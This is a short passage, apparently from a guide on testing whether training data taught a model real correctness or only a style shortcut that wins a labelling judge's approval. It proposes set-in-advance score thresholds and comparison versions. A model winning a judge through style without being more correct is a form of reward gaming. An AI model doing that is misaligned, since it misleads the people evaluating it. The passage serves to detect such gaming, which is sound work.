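The developer should decide in advance which results would count against a shortcut. For example, suppose the original version scores 12 points higher than the starting model on the checkable questions. A style shortcut is an unlikely explanation if the equalised version gains at least 9 points, the style-only version gains at most 3, and the outside experts also prefer the original version to the starting model. If the style-only version matches the original's win rate with the labelling judge but correctness doesn't improve, the data mainly taught style. If the equalised and paraphrased versions both lose the improvement, the rewriting probably damaged the pairs, and the developer has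 to repeat the test with better rewrites.
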